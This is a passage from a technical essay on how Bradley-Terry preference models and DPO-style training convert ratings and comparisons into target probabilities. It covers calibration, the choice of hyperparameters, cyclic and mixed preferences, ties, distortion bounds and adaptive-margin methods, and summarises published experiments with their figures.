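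The developer also has to decide whose choices to collect. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each, and sorted the pairs into five equal groups by the gap between the rewards a trained reward model gave the two responses. In the group with the largest gaps, GPT-4 chose the same response all 12 times on more than half of the pairs. In the group with the smallest gaps, it did so on fewer than 40%, and its choices on nearly 40% of the pairs were split between 6 to 6 and 9 to 3. GPT-4's choices were more consistent when the gap was larger, as Bradley-Terry predicts.

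But the repeated judgments measure only how consistent GPT-4 is with itself. A judge that picks the same response 95% of the time will be unanimous over 12 judgments in 54% of cases, so GPT-4's consistency on the clearest pairs was probably around 95%. On the clear pairs where it was unanimous, its choice matched the dataset's human label only 83% of the time. Fitting gamma to GPT-4's repeated choices would give a larger value than fitting it to the human labels, so a gamma meant to predict human preferences has to be fitted to choices made by people.

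### Adjusting the scale after training

Gamma doesn't have to produce realistic probabilities, because a developer can correct them after training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes Platt scaling, which takes a trained classifier's output z and replaces its probability with sigmoid(a × z + b). The values of a and b minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data, while the network stays fixed. Temperature scaling is the one-parameter version. It divides z by a temperature T, so a = 1/T and b = 0. Guo and colleagues tested several methods on image and document classifiers and found that temperature scaling, the simplest, was often the most effective.

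For preference pairs, b has to be 0. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the reward gap and should turn a probability of 70% into 30%, which would not happen with a nonzero b. Suppose a model predicts a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%, on a group of held-out pairs, but the response it favours is the labelled winner in only 75% of them. The best temperature for the group is 2, which halves the gap to 1.1 and lowers the predicted probability to 75%.

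This rescaling does not change accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also notes for image classifiers. A developer can therefore choose gamma by validation accuracy and then fit T for calibration. Guo and colleagues say that in practice the same held-out data can be used for both.

Without this second step, the gamma that gives the best accuracy can give poor probabilities. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Late in training, its negative log-likelihood on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, because its confidence in its predictions became less accurate. Choosing gamma by accuracy could similarly favour an overconfident reward model.

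The effect of temperature scaling on generated text depends on the training method. After DPO, dividing beta × Delta by T changes the reported preference probabilities but not the language model or its output. With a separate reward model, T changes the rewards used in reinforcement learning, so the developer has to choose lambda after fitting T or adjust lambda to match.

Faults in the labels also affect the temperature fitted to them. On UltraFeedback's labels, the fitted temperature would be finite because the trained model misorders some held-out pairs, but it would reflect how well the model predicts GPT-4's ratings. Calibrating the model to human preferences again requires labels from human choices.

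### Whether accuracy predicts a better language model

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained with it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each one in turn as the true reward and measured the other nine against it. For each of the nine, they compared how much the true reward improved from optimising that model with how much it improved from optimising the true reward itself.

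They optimised in two ways: with best-of-n selection, and with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they ran without a KL penalty. The table shows how closely accuracy on RewardBench tracked the result:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

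The last row is the most relevant to tuning because it measures what happens when a developer picks the most accurate reward model. The score is 1 if that choice always leads to the best language model and 0.5 if it always leads to the second best. A random choice among nine reward models would score about 0.31. Picking by accuracy is clearly better than guessing, but it often misses the best model, especially with PPO. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. This matters here because a search over gamma will usually compare models with similar accuracy.

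Calibration error predicted the result much less well than accuracy did. In a version of the experiment with five responses per prompt, its rank correlation with the result was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy. A low calibration error is therefore no reason to prefer a value of gamma if the goal is better text. Wen and colleagues had more success changing the test data. For the same total number of responses, using more responses per prompt and fewer prompts generally made accuracy a better predictor. Accuracy was less informative when the test prompts differed in meaning from the prompts used for PPO.

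The ten reward models differed because of flipped labels, whereas the models in a search over gamma differ in how far apart their rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can matter. It defines reward variance as the variance of the rewards over the responses that the language model currently writes. If this variance is low, the responses get nearly the same reward, the gradient is tiny, and reinforcement learning makes slow progress. The paper proves that this can happen even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

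To test the theory, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, served as the true reward and supplied the labels. Five of the reward models differed in the share of their training pairs that came from Pythia itself, with UltraFeedback supplying the rest. For a sixth, Razin and colleagues squeezed the true rewards closer together without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale:

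| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from Pythia | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from Pythia | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across all the reward models, the correlation with the increase in true reward after one epoch was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlation for accuracy isn't a general rule, since it comes from a handful of reward models that include one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They also found that with a less accurate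 reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall, so accuracy matters more the longer training lasts.

In MMPO, if the reward model matches its targets, halving gamma halves every reward gap. This cuts reward variance to a quarter but leaves accuracy unchanged. With lambda and the learning rate fixed, the lower variance slows reinforcement learning, which a developer comparing gammas could mistake for a sign of a worse reward model. Putting all rewards on a common scale before reinforcement learning, as Razin and colleagues did, removes this effect. But rescaling can't add distinctions that the reward model never learned, such as those between kinds of response that only the language model being trained produces. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs doesn't detect this weakness. Of the three trained reward models in the table, the one with the highest accuracy on those pairs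 does worst on Pythia's own responses.

Razin and colleagues also trained several versions of Pythia and Llama 3.2 with four public reward models, and found that the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. Best-of-n selection is simpler because there is no gradient to flatten, and a reward model that ranks responses perfectly always picks the best one. Validation accuracy is therefore a better criterion for choosing gamma when the reward model will be used for best-of-n selection than when it will be used for reinforcement learning.

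Neither of these studies used DPO, where the same network ranks the responses and generates the text. The evidence for DPO is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, the version of their method with the highest preference accuracy produced worse text than a less accurate version. Accuracy seems good enough to rule out bad values of gamma, but choosing among the remaining values requires comparing the responses of the models trained with them.

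### How developers choose beta

Few developers use rating-based targets, so there is little common practice for choosing gamma. For beta, published recipes range from a careful search to no search at all.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, fixes beta at 5 for all three of its DPO runs. Its developers searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs instead, because they found that performance rises up to a point that depends on the task and then declines. Their beta is on a different scale from the usual 0.1 because the loss in *Olmo 3* divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. For two responses of 200 tokens, it is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 5 / 200 = 0.025. For two responses of 50 tokens, the equivalent is 0.1. As with gamma, a value of beta can be reused directly only in a loss that measures the log-ratio in the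 same unit.

*GAW-PO* (2026) follows the *Olmo 3* recipe for its baselines in most respects but uses a fixed beta of 0.1 for DPO. It also uses 0.1 for IPO's coefficient, on the grounds that the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. Another baseline was SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. At SimPO's recommended learning rate, the model didn't learn at all in this setting. Because a published value can fail this badly in a different setting, outperforming a baseline with untuned defaults is weak evidence for a new method.

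Other developers run a small search. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tries three betas for DPO with each starting model: 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 for Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. For its own variant of DPO, the candidates are at least ten times as large, from 0.3 to 3. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) comes closest to tuning by validation accuracy. The model's task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, so the preferred response is the correct answer, and accuracy on held-out questions directly measures how well the model does its task. The study first varied the learning rate with beta at 0.2, then varied beta at the best learning rate. A beta of 0.2 performed best, but only by a modest margin.

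Searching one parameter at a time takes fewer runs but can miss the best combination, because a learning rate chosen at one value of beta tends to work best with betas near that value. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) varies both together, using four learning rates and betas of 5 and 10. It repeats the search for each dataset with the same number of settings, so that no dataset gets extra attempts. It then runs the best configuration with five random seeds and, following the earlier Tülu 3 recipe, keeps the best run. This is a reasonable way to produce a good model but a poor way to compare methods, because the best of five results is partly luck. An average over the seeds would be more informative.

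*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives the strongest reason for searching over beta and the learning rate together. It finds that performance is sensitive to their combination, and that good settings don't reliably carry over to other model sizes or preference datasets. Kim and colleagues used different gammas for different model sizes, which fits this pattern. But adding gamma to the search multiplies the number of training runs. Four gammas, three betas and three learning rates require 36 runs, before any repetition with other seeds.

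The same study found that partial runs already give useful information about the ranking after roughly 20% to 30% of training. A developer could therefore stop all 36 runs after a quarter of their steps and finish only the best four, which would take as much computation as 12 full runs. This is riskier with soft targets than with ordinary DPO. In Kim and colleagues' 7B experiment, MMPO's MT-bench score dropped early, which suggests that an early cut could eliminate settings that would eventually do best.

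## Where the Bradley-Terry conversion can misstate preferences

Some preferences don't fit the formula p = sigmoid(gamma × m), even with the best gamma that tuning can find. The formula assumes that every response has a single score, that only the difference between two scores affects the choice, that disagreement is random variation around those scores, and that one scale suits every pair. Each assumption fails in realistic cases, though the damage to the trained model is often smaller than the error in the probabilities.

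### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose annotators choose response A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. This can happen even if each annotator's preferences are consistent. If a third of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Adding a smaller group with the opposite rankings brings these majorities down to 60%.

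If each pair appears equally often in the data, every response wins half of its comparisons. Bradley-Terry then gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The problem is hard to detect from the average loss, because 0.693 is only slightly above the lowest possible average, 0.673. MMPO's targets can't represent a cycle either, because if A's rating is above B's and B's is above C's, A's is also above C's.

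Equal rewards are a sensible answer to a symmetric cycle, since no response has a better claim than the others. A lopsided cycle causes more trouble:

| Comparison | Actual share | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit ranks the less preferred response higher in two of the three pairs. A language model that maximised this reward would always write A, although 60% of people prefer C to A. The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects, because extra comparisons between A and C would raise C's reward.

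*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses Nash learning from human feedback, a method that does not give each response a single score. It treats the problem as a game in which two players each choose a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. The language model learns a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In the lopsided cycle, the model writes C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each, and wins exactly half of its comparisons against any fixed response.

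Sun, Shen and Ton acknowledge that Bradley-Terry can't represent cycles. They defend the formula by setting out the assumptions under which it holds, starting with the assumption that every response has one true utility. Cycles may be rare in practice, but the usual datasets can't show whether they are. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain a cycle. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, but its labels come from ratings, which can't produce cycles.

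### Odds that multiply

If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the Bradley-Terry odds of A beating C are 9 to 1, or 90%. Thurstone's bell curve gives 91%, so the choice of curve hardly matters here. Neither calculation accounts for what the responses have in common, which is a more serious problem.

Suppose B is a playful answer and C is a formal one, and people are evenly split between them. A is identical to B except that it corrects a spelling mistake, and 95% of people choose A over B because they notice the correction. Bradley-Terry then implies that 95% would also choose A over C, yet people who prefer a formal answer won't change their minds over one spelling mistake. If the true figure is 51%, the best fit to equal numbers of all three comparisons is 79% for A over B, 67% for A over C and 34% for B over C. Fitting the comparisons with A has therefore moved the prediction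 for B over C from 50% to 34%, although the spelling correction has no effect on how people choose between B and C.

The error comes from the noise derivation's assumption that each response has an independent disturbance. A reader who dislikes playful answers dislikes both A and B, so their disturbances are correlated. Thurstone's general law includes a correlation term for this situation, but estimating correlations requires many comparisons of related responses, which preference datasets seldom have. The best defense of Bradley-Terry is that the two responses in a training pair usually differ in many ways, so near-copies are uncommon.

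A bounded rating scale can also hide preferences between responses near its top. With gamma at 1.1, a one-point difference in rating gives a target of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If a response is rated 9, one that beats it at 3 to 1 should get a 10, and one that beats the second at 3 to 1 should get an 11. If the scale ends at 10, the judge has to give both of the better responses a 10, so the target for that pair is 50% instead of 75%.

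A developer can partly fix this by applying a nonlinear function to the ratings before subtracting them. If people choose a 10 over a 9 in 80% of comparisons but a 5 over a 4 in only 60%, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the step from 9 to 10 should count about 3.4 times as much as the step from 4 to 5. This keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and drops only the assumption that all rating points are equal. The function still can't separate two responses that both received a 10.

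### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. When people have no preference between two equally rated responses, MMPO gives the pair a target of one half. That is also the target for a pair where everyone has a preference and half favor each response.

Statisticians have extended the formula to three outcomes. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a parameter θ of at least 1 makes a clear win harder:

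P(A wins) = a / (a + θ × b), P(B wins) = b / (b + θ × a),

and the rest is the probability of a tie. Here a and b are the strengths of the two responses. This is what happens if a person declares a tie whenever the felt difference is too small, with ln θ as the threshold in reward units. Davidson's model of 1970 instead adds a term for ties to the denominator:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν × sqrt(a × b)), P(tie) = ν × sqrt(a × b) / (a + b + ν × sqrt(a × b)).

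With θ at 2 and ν at 1, both models give equally strong responses one third wins for each side and one third ties. Strengths of 3 and 1 give:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75% | none | 25% |
| Rao-Kupper | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Davidson | 52% | 30% | 17% |

Davidson's model keeps the odds among judgments that aren't ties at 3 to 1, so those odds still multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the Rao-Kupper model, they are 4.2 to 1 and don't multiply.

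A developer who counts each tie as half a win for each side gets a target of 67% from the Davidson figures. This implies a reward gap of 0.73 instead of 1.10, so frequent ties understate the better response's advantage. A three-outcome model avoids this, but annotators must be able to declare a tie. Equal ratings are a poor substitute for declared ties, as the HelpSteer2 comparisons showed.

### When people want different things

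Suppose 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B. Bradley-Terry gives A a reward advantage of ln 1.5, or 0.41, which corresponds to a margin of 0.37 rating points at a gamma of 1.1. It would give the same advantage if every rater found the two responses almost equally good and chose A 60% of the time. If each rater were asked twice, those with fixed tastes would always repeat their answer, while those who choose at random with a 60% chance of A would repeat theirs only 52% of the time. Ordinary preference data can't distinguish the two cases because they contain only one anonymous answer per comparison.

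*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for the missing information, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or which instructions they received. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. This is because maximum likelihood matches each response's expected wins to its actual wins, as in the roast pork example. If all responses face the same opponents equally often, a response with more wins needs a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any value.

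The Borda count can differ from the average benefit. In one example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the low-income minority benefits greatly from hearing about it. The majority's comparisons train the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would do more good on average.

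Ratings can preserve the strength of preference that comparisons lose. Suppose 80% of the students come from high-income families and the groups give these ratings:

| Answer | High-income students | Low-income students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 7 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Leaves it out | 8 | 1 | 6.6 |

The average margin is 1 point in favour of mentioning the grant. With gamma at 1.1, the target for that answer is 75%, although only 20% of students would choose it. The target is a poor prediction of votes, but it favours the answer with the higher average benefit. This argument for the target assumes that a rating point means the same for both groups. The average also gives extreme ratings their full weight, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

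Bradley-Terry still ranks responses by average utility when disagreement is milder. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that this holds if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response, independently between responses and without an unusual distribution. But they prove too that no method can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons alone.

Their own method is meant to detect hidden context by learning a distribution of utilities for each response. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged part of the data for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The reward model could therefore detect the mixture without data on which instructions the annotators had received.

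They then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher on 25% of them. Scoring each response by the low end of its utility distribution reduced this to 13% for one version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this cautious scoring, the same version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32%, so the gain depends on penalising responses whose value is disputed. These figures describe the reward models' rankings, and a language model trained with them might behave differently.

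### How much average benefit comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted language model could achieve to the average utility of the trained one. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their "temperature" beta multiplies the utility difference inside the sigmoid, so it corresponds to gamma. We call it g here because its unit is the whole range of utility instead of one rating point.

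If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(g / 2) × (1 + exp(−g)) / (1 − exp(−g))

when there are many responses, even with unlimited users. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of a Bradley-Terry reward model is at most the square of this number. To express these results in rating points, suppose that a rating of 1 means a utility of 0 and a rating of 10 means a utility of 1, so that g is 9 × gamma:

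| Gamma per rating point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Upper bound for Bradley-Terry | 2.4 | 5.3 | 25 | 98 |

The bounds grow with gamma because it is harder to tell from decisive choices how strongly people feel. Suppose g = 5, and 2.5% of users give response A a utility of 1 and all other responses 0, while everyone else gives A 0 and all the others 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but it shifts a user's choice probability away from one half only about 40 times as much. Since the majority is 39 times as large, the two groups' effects nearly cancel. Every pair of responses comes out close to 50%, and nobody can tell from the votes that A has about two and a half times the average utility of the others. Votes from a noisier population would be more informative, because choice probabilities would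 follow the strength of preference more closely. A developer can't get this benefit by lowering gamma in training, because g describes how people actually choose.

A limit on how far the language model may move from its reference can make matters worse for Bradley-Terry. This example follows the construction in their proof, again with g at 5:

| Response | Utility for 95% of users | Utility for 5% of users | Average utility |
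|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

In a direct comparison, people choose A over B 69% of the time, but A wins only 4.2% of comparisons against C, while B wins 5.6%. If C appears in the data more than about 28 times as often as A or B, those comparisons dominate and B gets a higher reward than A. This does no harm if the language model can write C. But if the reference model almost never writes C and the KL limit prevents training from changing that, training favours B, which has about a quarter of A's average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with g. It has no upper limit if the developer can choose which responses appear together.

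These are worst cases, and the exponential one arises only when the comparison data are very different from what the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. Nash learning matches the lower bound exactly in all these settings, so some of Bradley-Terry's distortion comes from fitting a single score. Average utility can also be high even when a minority is harmed, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends distortion to separate groups.

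### One scale for every pair

Even if everyone shares the same goals, some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose a correct answer to an arithmetic problem gets a 9 and an incorrect one gets a 7, and 99% of people prefer the correct answer. Two poems also get a 9 and a 7, but only 65% of people prefer the first. Matching these preferences takes a gamma of 2.3 for the arithmetic pair and 0.31 for the poems. A single gamma of 1.1 gives both pairs a target of 90%.

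Fitting a separate gamma to each pair is impossible with one label per pair, so methods that vary the scale need another source for it. Most use the reward gap that a model currently predicts, as in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025). Beta-DPO (Wu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts beta for a whole batch of pairs at a time. Chittepu and colleagues instead use preferences over preferences, which are judgments about which of two preferences is stronger.

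| Method | What it varies | Pairs it strengthens | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Preference Scaling | Scale of the reward gap, like a beta per pair | Clear ones | Simulated robots earned 6%, 9% and 28% more reward |
| Beta-DPO | Beta, per batch | Close ones | 0.4 to 2.2 points above DPO on chat benchmarks |
| Dynamic target margins | Offset | Clear ones | 4.4% average relative gain over the best other method |
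| Margin-Adaptive DPO | Loss weight | Close ones | Wins minus losses of 31 to 35 points against DPO |
| Preferences over preferences | Offset | Those judged stronger | About 8 points higher preference accuracy |

None of these methods changes the soft target directly. They also disagree about which pairs deserve more influence, yet all of them report gains.

*Adaptive Preference Scaling* uses the loss −τ × log sigmoid(u / τ) + ρ × τ, where u is the predicted reward gap, ρ is a constant and τ is chosen for each pair during training, within fixed bounds. If ρ is −0.5, the best τ for a correctly ordered pair keeps sigmoid(u / τ) at about 80% wherever the bounds allow. The gradient with respect to u then has a size of about 0.2, whether the gap is 0.3 or 3. Under the ordinary loss, it would be 0.43 for a gap of 0.3 and 0.05 for a gap of 3, so this method gives less weight to widening small gaps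 and more to widening large ones.

The rewards no longer match the log-odds. If τ can range from 0.1 to 5, a true preference probability of 60% leads to a reward gap of 0.04 instead of 0.41, and 90% leads to a gap of 11 instead of 2.20. The ordinary formula would convert those gaps to probabilities of 51% and 99.998%. The method may still train a better policy, as it did on all three robot tasks. In a dialogue test with Llama 2 7B, a variant raised the win rate from 53.4% to 56.0%.

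*Beta-DPO.* Rho gives the rule for Beta-DPO as beta = base beta × (1 + k × (average Delta − threshold)), where k is between 0 and 1. Batches in which the model already separates winners from losers get a larger beta, so they need a smaller Delta. Beta can become negative. With a base of 0.1 and k at 0.6, a batch whose average Delta is 2 below the threshold gets a beta of −0.02, which would train the model towards the losers. Beta-DPO also favours pairs whose Delta is near the threshold when it samples from each batch, so its gains don't come from varying beta alone. The figures in the table are from tests by Sun, Wu and colleagues with four language models.

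The gamma-PO method uses dynamic target margins. Its gamma is an offset, as in the fixed-offset methods, but it is larger for pairs with a larger current gap. Adding gamma-PO to SimPO raised the average benchmark score of Llama 3 8B from 44.1 to 47.1 and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 40.2 to 46.0. With 20% of the labels flipped, it raised the score of Mistral 7B from 23.1 to 24.7.

Sun, Wu and colleagues describe the method as a form of adaptive label smoothing. Their derivation equates the values of the two losses, but in training a larger offset strengthens the push to widen the gap, while more smoothing weakens it.

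Margin-Adaptive DPO uses a separate reward model to estimate the gap h in favour of each labelled winner. It then weights the pair's loss by sigmoid(c × h) / sigmoid(h), where c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. If annotators labelled a close pair many times, this weighting would move the reward gap that minimises the loss from h to c × h. With one label per pair, the weighting only rescales the loss, so still no finite gap minimises it.

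The weights also almost discard labels on close pairs that contradict the reward model, and this effect may matter more. With c at 4, a pair with an estimated gap of 1 gets a weight of 1.34 if the label agrees with the reward model and 0.07 if it doesn't. Rho found that the treatment of close pairs produced most of the gain. With that part alone, wins minus losses against the untrained model were 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. Filtering out doubtful labels could explain much of this gain. The tests used one dataset of Reddit summaries and one 7B model, and the lead over beta-DPO was much smaller, at 2 to 11 points.

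All five methods add settings for the developer to tune. Most of their tests measure the quality of the trained model, but better text doesn't show that a method has found the right scale for each pair. A model's current gap is also weak evidence of how much people would disagree, since it depends on what the model has learned so far. A direct test would be to collect repeated human choices on pairs with the same margin and check whether a per-pair scale predicts those choices better than a single gamma.

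### Whether the correct order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton offer a defence against all of these objections. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to find good ones. Any transformation that preserves the order is therefore harmless, even if it changes every preference probability. They call this property order consistency and prove that a model which agrees closely with noisy annotations will also mostly agree with the true order, provided that annotators are more reliable when the true difference is larger.

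They support the argument with a reward model that doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula. It learns to classify each response separately as a winner or a loser, and the classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, a stronger reward model supplied the preference labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The trained reward models then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, so picking good responses evidently doesn't require realistic pair probabilities. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

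Best-of-n selection is the most favourable test for this defence because it uses only the order of the rewards. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Cubing them gives 8, 1 and 0, which keeps the same order, so best-of-n selection would pick the same response. But the implied probability that the first beats the second rises from 73% to 99.9%. Cubing would also change the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If all three responses are equally likely under the reference model and lambda is 1, the optimal model writes the first response 67% of the time with the original rewards and 99.9% with the cubed ones.

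The ranking of individual responses also doesn't determine the ranking of language models that produce them with different probabilities. With the original rewards, a model that always writes the second response has the same average reward as one that writes the first and third equally often. With the cubed rewards, their averages are 1 and 4, respectively.

The defence also assumes that a correct order exists, but cyclic preferences have none. In a population with mixed preferences, the Borda count and the average utility can give different orders, so a reward model may reproduce the Borda order perfectly and still get the order by average utility wrong. Ordering the training pairs correctly does not prevent this, because the labels themselves favour the majority's choice.

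In MMPO, order consistency doesn't justify any particular target probability, because every positive gamma preserves the order of the ratings. By that standard, a target of 75% is no more correct than one of 90%. Finding out whether three in four people would pick the higher-rated response requires data on people's choices.
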